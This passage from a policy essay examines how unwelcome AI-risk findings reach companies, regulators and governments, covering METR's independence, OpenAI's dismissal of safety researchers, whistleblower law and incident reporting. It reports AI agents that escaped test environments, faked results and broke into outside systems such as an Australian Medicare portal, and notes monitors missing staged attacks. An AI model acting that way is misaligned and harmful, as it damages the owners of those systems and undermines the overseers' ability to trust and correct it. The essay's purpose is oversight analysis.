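Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

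METR acknowledges in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with companies influenced both the option to leave silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each choice is defensible, but all of them favor the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

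Gyges is right that METR cannot stop a release or insist on staying, but the record doesn't support the claim that it is no check at all. Its question about training pressure led to a correction in Anthropic's report in 2025, and in November 2026 it published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic's chief executive. METR is useful mostly because it asks for evidence and publishes its opinion. It would be much less useful if a company wanted to hide something.

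Better access won't solve the problem of reviewers who share the company's assumptions. They would form the "amen chorus" that the National Intelligence Council's vice chairman expected from outside experts in 2002. People who evaluate AI for catastrophic risks often know the people who write the risk reports and have usually thought about the same dangers in the same terms. Friendship might make the evaluators lenient, but a shared interest in catastrophe might also make both groups overestimate the danger, in which case a low estimate would be the unwelcome one.

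More reviewers would help only if they thought differently from one another, because averaging their opinions does not remove an error they all make. A security engineer from outside the field might ask why an AI agent has internet access at all, while an alignment researcher would ask what its behavior shows about its goals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators it works with, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and reports early talks with several more, including Hugging Face.

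Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise in the particular systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. She also said that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A reviewer who tests only the model could therefore underestimate the danger.

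Even an expert reviewer with full access can only publish an objection, and the company does not have to answer it. After the voluntary 2025 review, Anthropic had no duty to report whether it had followed METR's advice on documenting incidents. A deadline for a written reply would have forced Anthropic to accept the advice or explain why not, several months before the fourth incident came to light.

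### Compulsory reviews and the case for secrecy

Anthropic's policy requires external review only "in certain circumstances". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why a company would ever decline a review. He cites Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who considers external reviews high-stakes and experimental. Mowshowitz replies that the reviews can't delay a release, so the company may as well have them. He is right that a review without a veto is a small burden on the company. But if every report needed one now, the few qualified reviewers would have to rush, and a rushed approval could be worse than none because people would rely on it.

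Serious incidents are a better place to start because there are fewer of them and the need is obvious. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies track all such incidents and investigate the worst ones thoroughly, with independent researchers leading or checking the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents that defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

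A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Hugging Face investigation would go further and legally require such investigations above a set level of severity. The commenter's model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Such a requirement would have prevented OpenAI from choosing which week the investigators examined.

Developers' main objection is confidentiality. Anthropic argues that some of the evidence would help people misuse its models, and that some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It defended the November redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is partly a safety argument, since publishing a faster way to build AI could leave everyone less time to make it safe. But the same reasoning would justify hiding most evidence about how fast a company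 is progressing, which the public needs to judge the risk.

The need for secrecy justifies limiting who reads the evidence, but not letting the company decide alone. A second reviewer, chosen by someone else, could read the same files and publish one page on whether they support the first reviewer's conclusion. This would address METR's warning that its November evidence had several plausible interpretations. But it would also increase the risk of a leak and take up the time of scarce experts.

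METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. A short standard could fix several weaknesses in METR's reviews.

| Rule | Weakness it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Announce participants before work starts | A company can leave silently | Some will refuse to join |
| Let the reviewer choose which records to see | The company sets the scope | More staff time; more people see secrets |
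| Publish the review of the first version | Revisions hide the original weaknesses | Companies may stop sharing early drafts |
| Report whether the withheld evidence made the reviewer more or less worried | Readers cannot judge redactions | It may hint at what the secret is |
| Require a signed reply within 30 days | Nobody has to answer the review | Lawyers may write the reply |

Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but less power, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

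## What happens to people who press an unwelcome finding

Outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them what a company's files leave out, and those employees can lose their jobs for it. The best-documented Iraq cases came after the invasion, when two CIA analysts tried to correct the estimate they had worked on.

### Two analysts at the CIA's weapons center

In the summer of 2003 the agencies sent a team of analysts to Iraq to investigate its biological weapons program. None of the people Curveball had named as designers of the mobile factories knew who he was. By the end of October, analysts from WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center, had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false".

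One of them also took the case to his managers. According to the WMD Commission, his office director "read the riot act" to him and accused him of "making waves" and being "biased". He told the commission that managers later asked him to leave WINPAC. According to the analysts, a chemical weapons analyst who wanted to publish a reassessment in late 2003 was also "told to leave".

The managers had some reasons to wait. The CIA's inspector general found that they wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work, that the agency was still trying to get access to Curveball, and that WINPAC's biological analysts disagreed strongly with one another. But these reasons became much weaker after the CIA questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. By March 2005, WINPAC had still not published a reassessment of Iraq's biological program.

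The biological analyst had also complained to the CIA's ombudsman for politicization in November 2003 that managers would not let him correct an error. The ombudsman asked only whether anyone had pressed analysts to change their analysis, and found that nobody had. He then passed the matter to the managers' superior, the head of the analytical directorate, who met the analysts and explained why no reassessment was needed.

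In the April 2004 survey, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts reported managers who made opposing views hard to publish, compared with 23 percent across the directorate, so WINPAC does not appear unusual. These figures could understate how often dissenters met this obstacle, because the survey missed people who had already left and included analysts who agreed with the consensus and had no opposing view to publish. If only a third of WINPAC's analysts had ever held an opposing view, and only they noticed the obstacle, then about half of that third reported it.

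In the same survey, 7 percent of WINPAC's analysts said they had experienced or seen a judgment changed to suit a customer's preference. This suggests that such changes sometimes happened, but it does not contradict the commission's finding that political pressure changed no judgment on Iraq, because the survey did not ask only about Iraq.

### How one dismissal silences other people

After a dismissal, managers may see less dissent because colleagues have watched what happened and decided to keep quiet. Nobody can count the memos these colleagues don't write, so managers can't tell how much dissent they are missing.

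Suppose the head of a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If it does, five employees will notice, and each has a 60 percent chance of reporting it. If nobody reports anything, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.3 percent, so silence is very reassuring. Now suppose the company dismisses someone who had pressed an unwelcome finding, and each employee's chance of reporting a flaw drops to 10 percent. The same silence then leaves the chance of a flaw at about 13 percent. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the employees decide independently and never raise false alarms.)

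The head of the company may not know that the staff have become more cautious, and will then be far too confident.

Even a justified dismissal can discourage criticism if colleagues don't know the reason for it. If a company fires someone for selling secrets to a competitor, but colleagues know only that the person criticized the company and then lost the job, they may conclude that criticism is dangerous. American intelligence analysts faced the same uncertainty in 2025, when leaders gave only general reasons for removing senior officials whose agencies had produced unwelcome assessments.

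### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. Jasmine Wang was a program manager who, according to the three, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

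OpenAI said on October 9 that it had parted ways with three safety researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

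The researchers deny wrongdoing. Each has described publicly what OpenAI told them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; nothing in writing and no details | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
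| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the recipients as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's account of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the technology news site The Information.

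They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones. OpenAI replied that it agreed. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

In its statements that week, OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, who had received it or which rules they had broken. It also did not say who had investigated, or whether it had treated other employees the same way for similar breaches. METR declined to comment.

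Some of this could be honest disagreement. OpenAI may believe that Korbak told METR more than it had authorized, while Korbak believes he did what the company asked. Wang says her case concerns an email account, not an outside evaluator. But Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which OpenAI flatly denies. An outsider would need the investigation file and records of how OpenAI handled similar breaches to judge who is right.

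The evidence for a chilling effect is also limited, because the researchers who claim it know the people they worked with but have an interest in the dispute. OpenAI could test their claim by running an anonymous survey like the CIA's every few months and publishing the results. It could also tell its staff what kinds of messages had broken its rules. Privacy and possible lawsuits may be good reasons not to discuss individuals, but they don't prevent a company from explaining a rule.

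OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) covers the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive from a document about preparing for advanced AI, then shared it with three outside researchers for comment. He said OpenAI treated this as a leak, although staff often asked outsiders for comments in this way. OpenAI disputed his account and said his concerns had not led to his departure. If staff and managers still disagreed in 2026 about what people could tell outside researchers, OpenAI had not made its rules clear enough.

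### Speaking after leaving

Some employees resign before they speak. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) there and at OpenAI. He warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped unite three senators with different views on AI behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

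On October 5 the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, to testify (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists two other former insiders as witnesses, Alex Turner from Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI, along with representatives of four AI companies. The insiders called for greater oversight (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026).

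Coxon, whom news reports call a whistleblower, resigned, and his best-known warning was about where the whole industry was heading. His case differs from that of an evaluator who reports that a particular model failed a particular test. An evaluator's finding may depend on secret records, which the evaluator can no longer access after resigning. Resigning also removes a skeptic from the company. It suits someone who wants to change public opinion better than someone who wants to correct next month's risk report.

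Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. That June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Right to Warn". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that they wanted companies to adopt four principles to protect whistleblowers and critics. One was an anonymous way for employees to report risks to the company's board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.

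### What the law protects

The main laws and the leading federal bill protect reports to managers and governments, but they mostly leave out the independent organization.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of leading AI developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
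| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate, and public bodies holding hearings |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or the authorities; the public, under certain conditions |
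| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress and superiors |

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many findings that matter to a risk report fall below this level. For example, an evaluator who discovers that monitors miss half of the subtle attacks in a test might struggle to show that this poses a specific danger of catastrophe.

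The evaluator may have a better case if the company conceals the result. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee who reasonably believes that a risk report contradicts the company's own tests can therefore report a violation. This option might also help someone who thinks the company is exaggerating a danger, whereas the rule about specific dangers protects only people who warn of one.

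SB 53 probably would not have covered Coxon even as an employee, because pre-training researchers build models and do not normally assess the risk of incidents. The act's list of recipients does not include city councils either. California's general law protects people who testify before public bodies, but only if they have reason to believe they are revealing a violation of law, so a sincere warning that the whole industry is moving too fast would not be enough.

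Neither California law specifically protects an employee who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR, and the federal bill doesn't either. If Korbak had told his manager or the attorney general about a sufficiently serious danger, SB 53 would probably have protected him. It would not have protected him for telling METR the same thing, even though METR might have understood it better.

European law goes further. It protects people who go public if they reported to the authorities and got no proper response in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. A company also cannot use a confidentiality agreement to punish someone for a disclosure that was necessary to reveal a breach. But the disclosure still has to concern a breach of the AI Act, and a private conversation with an evaluator is not a report to the authorities and may not count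 as a public disclosure. It is also unclear how much European law could help someone an American company dismisses in San Francisco.

SB 53 makes it easier for a dismissed employee to win a lawsuit. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A company with good evidence of an unrelated breach can still win, so employees who plan to report a danger have reason to be especially careful with other people's files. Even if the employee wins, the lawsuit may end years after the decision the warning was meant to influence.

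Another part of SB 53 could get the warning to decision-makers in time. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers, send whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief the company's officers and directors on the reports at least quarterly. A quarter may be too long when a model is about to be released. Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small team. At WINPAC, only a few people had been to Iraq to investigate Curveball, so managers could easily have guessed who had written an anonymous memo about him.

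The New York City bills would add bounties for whistleblowers. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the bounties, private lawsuits, civil penalties and possible criminal penalties would together create substantial legal risk and uncertainty. The Chamber has an obvious interest in weaker rules. Another drawback of bounties is that they usually pay for evidence of wrongdoing, and nobody pays an evaluator for showing that a danger is smaller than the company believes.

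### When secrecy is legitimate

AI companies do have secrets they need to protect. Someone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Transcripts of a hacking test may describe unfixed security holes. A company also has to be able to trust the employees who see its customers' data. If every worried employee could decide alone what to disclose, some would misjudge the risk and cause the harm they wanted to prevent.

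Evaluators need some of the information that companies keep secret. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in September how technical changes to Astra would affect oversight of its agents' reasoning. A new way of building a model is commercially valuable, but it can also determine whether anyone can read the model's reasoning. A ban on discussing the design would leave an evaluator unable to judge the monitoring.

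Governments have long let people disclose secrets to a few approved recipients, such as inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees. An AI company can similarly let employees share confidential information with an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. It should decide before the review begins what employees may tell the evaluator. The terms Anthropic agreed with METR in October 2026 list what the company may remove from METR's publications, and employees need a similar list for their conversations with evaluators.

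An invented version for a review of a hacking incident could look like this:

| Category | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Transcripts of the incident; how often monitors missed staged attacks; disagreements among staff about the risk | Any employee may tell the evaluator without asking |
| Ask first | Unreleased training methods; other incidents | A named manager replies in writing within three working days, and the evaluator sees any refusal |
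| Closed | Model weights, passwords and customers' personal data | Employees may not share it, but may say that it exists and why it matters |

With a list like this, OpenAI and Korbak could at least have argued about a particular message and rule. The list would also help the company, because an employee who had sent an evaluator a password could not claim to have misunderstood the rules.

The company might put too much in the closed category, so the evaluator should see the list before agreeing to the review and publish the categories with its findings. No list can cover everything, and an employee who discovers something alarming may not want to wait three days. For urgent dangers, the company could let employees speak to the evaluator first and tell their manager the same day. Some employees will still share too much, but the evaluator's confidentiality agreement limits the damage.

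The company should also change how it disciplines people who have worked with an evaluator. It could give the employee a written reason and, for a year after the review, have independent directors examine any proposed dismissal before it becomes final. The directors should see how the company treated similar breaches by people who had not criticized it. This rule could tempt an underperforming employee to raise a weak concern for protection, and it would slow justified dismissals. But the company could immediately suspend the employee's access to its files, so a real leaker could not take any more while the directors examined the case.

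## How unwelcome estimates reach regulators and governments

Employees can take a warning to a regulator, but regulators get most of their information about AI risks from the companies. The European Union and California require the largest developers to send them certain reports, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models with the developers' consent.

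### What Europe's AI Office receives

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies providing the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act.

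A signatory must give the AI Office a model report before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. In it, the company explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that justification, and how it decided to proceed. It also attaches any reports from outside evaluators. Readers of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate would have benefited from all of this information. But the company does not have to include disagreements among its own staff, so the AI Office may never find out if managers overruled the people who tested the safeguards.

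The company must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. These duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But Latham & Watkins, another law firm, points out that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting an incident, so companies have some leeway.

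Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had powers that METR lacks, so it does not have to rely on what a company chooses to send. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand a model's weights, the source code and the same access as the company's own employees. It can make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can also reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, though someone first has to discover the error.

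The first serious test of these powers concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6, and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission could fine each company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

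Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act on the incidents because they happened during testing, which the Act exempts as research. Stanciuc's article also gives the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the AI Office can inspect a finished model thoroughly but has little authority over the tests in which the worst known incidents occurred.

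### The scientific panel's alerts

Outside experts can also warn the AI Office. The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 people, who may not work for an AI provider during their two-year terms. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate.

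The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the panel's members, 31 of 60, must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to start an investigation or close the alert. It must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but not if it closes an alert. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert, and a similar power would have been useful when DIA discredited the Iraqi major but left his report in circulation.

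The rules on evidence are weaker. A third of the members can authorize a request for a company's confidential documents. If the AI Office agrees, only the task's lead member and contributors, normally three people in all, may read them. As many as 57 members could therefore vote on an alert without having seen the main evidence. In 2002, Brian Jones's superiors similarly relied on a secret report that no specialist had read.

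Under these thresholds, if 25 members think a model is dangerous, they have enough votes to ask for the evidence but not enough to send an alert. The regulation does not provide for minority opinions, though the panel could allow them in its own rules of procedure.

So far the panel has influenced the AI Office in a simpler way, by contributing questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The requests covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, not just the incidents already in the news.

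### State laws and government institutes

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

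New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both states will learn of some dangers quickly. But California's quarterly summary could easily omit the doubts in the underlying assessments, as the NIE's Key Judgments did, and the law does not require the developer to attach those assessments.

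Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation run their own tests, so they see raw results and not only the company's account of them. The American body's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024, were meant to give it access to major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with the British institute on feedback to the companies. Neither body can compel a developer to hand over its records or delay a launch.

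| Route | What the recipient sees | Company staff's dissent? | Must anyone answer? | Can someone correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | The company's justification and any outside evaluations | Not required | No | The company must update it if the justification fails |
| EU qualified alert | The panel majority's reasons | Only if the panel learns of it | The AI Office must act or close it, without giving reasons | The panel can correct or withdraw it |
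| California reports | Incidents and summaries of internal risk | Not required | The state must review incident reports but need not reply | The developer may amend an incident report |
| British and American institutes | Their own test results | Only if the company shares it | No | They can repeat a test while they have access |

The institutes have the most direct evidence but the least power. The Commission could have both if it uses its right to employee-level access and asks to see internal disagreements as well as models. It should routinely request the evaluation team's last draft from before managers edited it. Companies might respond by keeping disagreements out of drafts, so the Commission would also have to interview some evaluators.

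### Ninety-two days to tell Australia

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

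| Period, 2026 | Length | What caused the delay |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not found the breach; a review of "billions" of past runs uncovered it |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but not told the Australian government |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | The warning moved from a public inbox to the prime minister's office |

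OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the security hole on September 15, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only several days later.

The email was fairly candid. It said that a model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, and that OpenAI had found no sign of access to patients' records, and it offered a briefing. But it described the incident as a "security vulnerability", which is a normal way to report a flaw that a researcher has found, although here an AI agent had already used the flaw without permission. An officer sorting tips therefore had little reason to think that the prime minister needed to know.

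Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The known harm was small. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reported that the agent took non-public files, but that the government did not believe it had accessed personal information. Still, Hollingworth's article describes three other government systems as potentially compromised, and faster disclosure would have let their owners start checking them weeks earlier.

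A reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle period. If OpenAI had treated the breach as serious under Europe's five-day rule, it would have reported it to Brussels by about August 17. The breach probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, because the law there generally requires a loss of control to cause death or injury. None of these rules required OpenAI to tell Australia.

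If a developer's agents enter a system without permission, the developer should therefore have to notify the system's owner and a named national contact within three days of finding out. The first sentence of the notice should say that an AI agent did it. These notices would reveal unfixed security holes, some would be false alarms, and a small agency could receive more than it can handle. The national contact should sort them so they don't sit in a general inbox.

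The first 54 days need a different remedy, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Regulators could require developers to monitor agents with internet access as they run and to keep records that staff can search quickly afterwards.

### How regulators can make the same mistakes

A regulator that presumes a company complies because it follows the Code may stop looking for dangers that the Code omits. Some of the people best placed to notice an omission helped to write the Code. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung all led working groups for it and now sit on the EU's scientific panel. So does Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated OpenAI's agents for METR. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. They are on these panels because few people know the subject so well. But if the people who wrote the Code, METR and both panels agree about a model, a minister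 should not count this as four independent opinions, just as the allied intelligence services that agreed about Iraq had not reached their views independently.

Shared evidence is a greater problem than shared members. Suppose three regulators read the same company file, and each has an 80 percent chance of spotting a serious danger if the evidence is in it. They will then all miss the danger less than 1 percent of the time. But if there is a 15 percent chance that the file omits the evidence, the chance that all three miss the danger is about 16 percent. A fourth reader lowers it only to 15 percent. Letting one of the three search the company's own records lowers it to about 8 percent, if that search finds omitted evidence half the time. (The numbers are invented.)

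Political commitments can make either kind of estimate unwelcome. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who oversees enforcement of the AI Act, also promotes the use of AI, and called for "making the EU a true AI Continent" in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*. There is no evidence that this goal has weakened enforcement. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. But her staff know that she wants to promote AI as well as enforce the Act, just as American analysts knew what the White House wanted before the Iraq war.

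A government can become just as committed to restricting AI. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. An official who found that such breaches were rare and easy to prevent would now weaken that case. Commission staff may also find it awkward to conclude that a company did nothing wrong once the Commission has opened formal proceedings against it.

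Regulators also depend on developers for expertise, and sometimes for the definition of an acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies have taken over decisions about risk that belong to democratic institutions. It contrasts this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, that experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people.

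Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military AI and dismiss fears of existential risk as speculative. Their argument about who should set the limit doesn't depend on that view, and it applies to Anthropic, which rewrote its own threshold for novel weapons. But a public limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a model exceeds it. Anthropic's team could not agree on a probability of catastrophe for Opus 4, so regulators may have to set limits on things they can measure, such as how often monitors miss staged attacks.

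### A separate assessment body

Governments could separate the people who assess AI risks from those who promote or regulate the industry. The UN's panel of 40 experts from all regions is one attempt to do this. In September 2026 it published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief. Nothing the panel wrote required a company or ministry to approve a product.

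But separation did not protect the panel from the usual problems. It released an unedited advance version as world leaders gathered in New York. The press release stated that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and only later that the brief did not predict a severe loss of control, so a minister who read only the opening paragraphs would have missed that caveat.

The panel also faces questions about its independence. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed. These ties don't show that its findings were wrong, and the brief was not lenient to OpenAI. But a new body will draw on the same small group of experts and funders as the old ones, so it should publish their interests and include people from other fields, such as aviation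 safety.

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the American cybersecurity agency CISA until 2025, calls for a council of AI companies' technical leaders and government security officials that would meet weekly. It would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. One senior White House official would receive the assessment and be accountable for what happened next. British planning for the occupation of Iraq had no such official.

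Easterly wants the council to identify "the most dangerous plausible story" that could explain the signals. She draws this lesson from the warnings before September 11. American analysts learned the same lesson, and it contributed to the mistaken estimate on Iraq a year later. The council should also have to write down the least dangerous plausible explanation and the evidence that would distinguish the two. The companies' representatives should supply facts about their own incidents but leave the judgment to others. Even with these rules, a secret weekly paper could become another daily brief, in which repeated claims look confirmed.

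### Minority opinions and a duty to respond

The EU could let a third of the scientific panel's members send a minority alert, since a third can already request a company's documents. The AI Office would have to give a reasoned answer within two weeks, and publish as much of the alert and its answer as confidentiality allows. Members who think the majority is exaggerating a danger should have the same right.

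However, twenty members who share an ideology could send alerts constantly, and a company could quote the minority whenever the majority criticized it. Members might also stop looking for agreement if they could always publish separately. The panel could reduce these problems by requiring each minority to name the evidence it disputes and the action it wants, and by limiting how often the same members may send an alert without new evidence.

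Ministers should also have a standing duty to respond, because a regulator may lack the authority to deal with a danger that affects defense or hospitals. British governments already commit to answering reports from parliamentary committees, normally within two months. The deadline for an AI warning should be shorter, perhaps 30 days. The minister should discuss the answer with colleagues first, since Chilcot found that Blair's government had skipped such discussions.

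Officials can write an empty reply to any warning, and a public answer can commit a minister to a judgment as firmly as the September dossier committed Blair. The reply should therefore give the minister's confidence in the answer, the evidence that would change that answer and the date of the next review. If the warning is secret, a parliamentary committee with access to the evidence should receive the full reply and check that the public version matches it.
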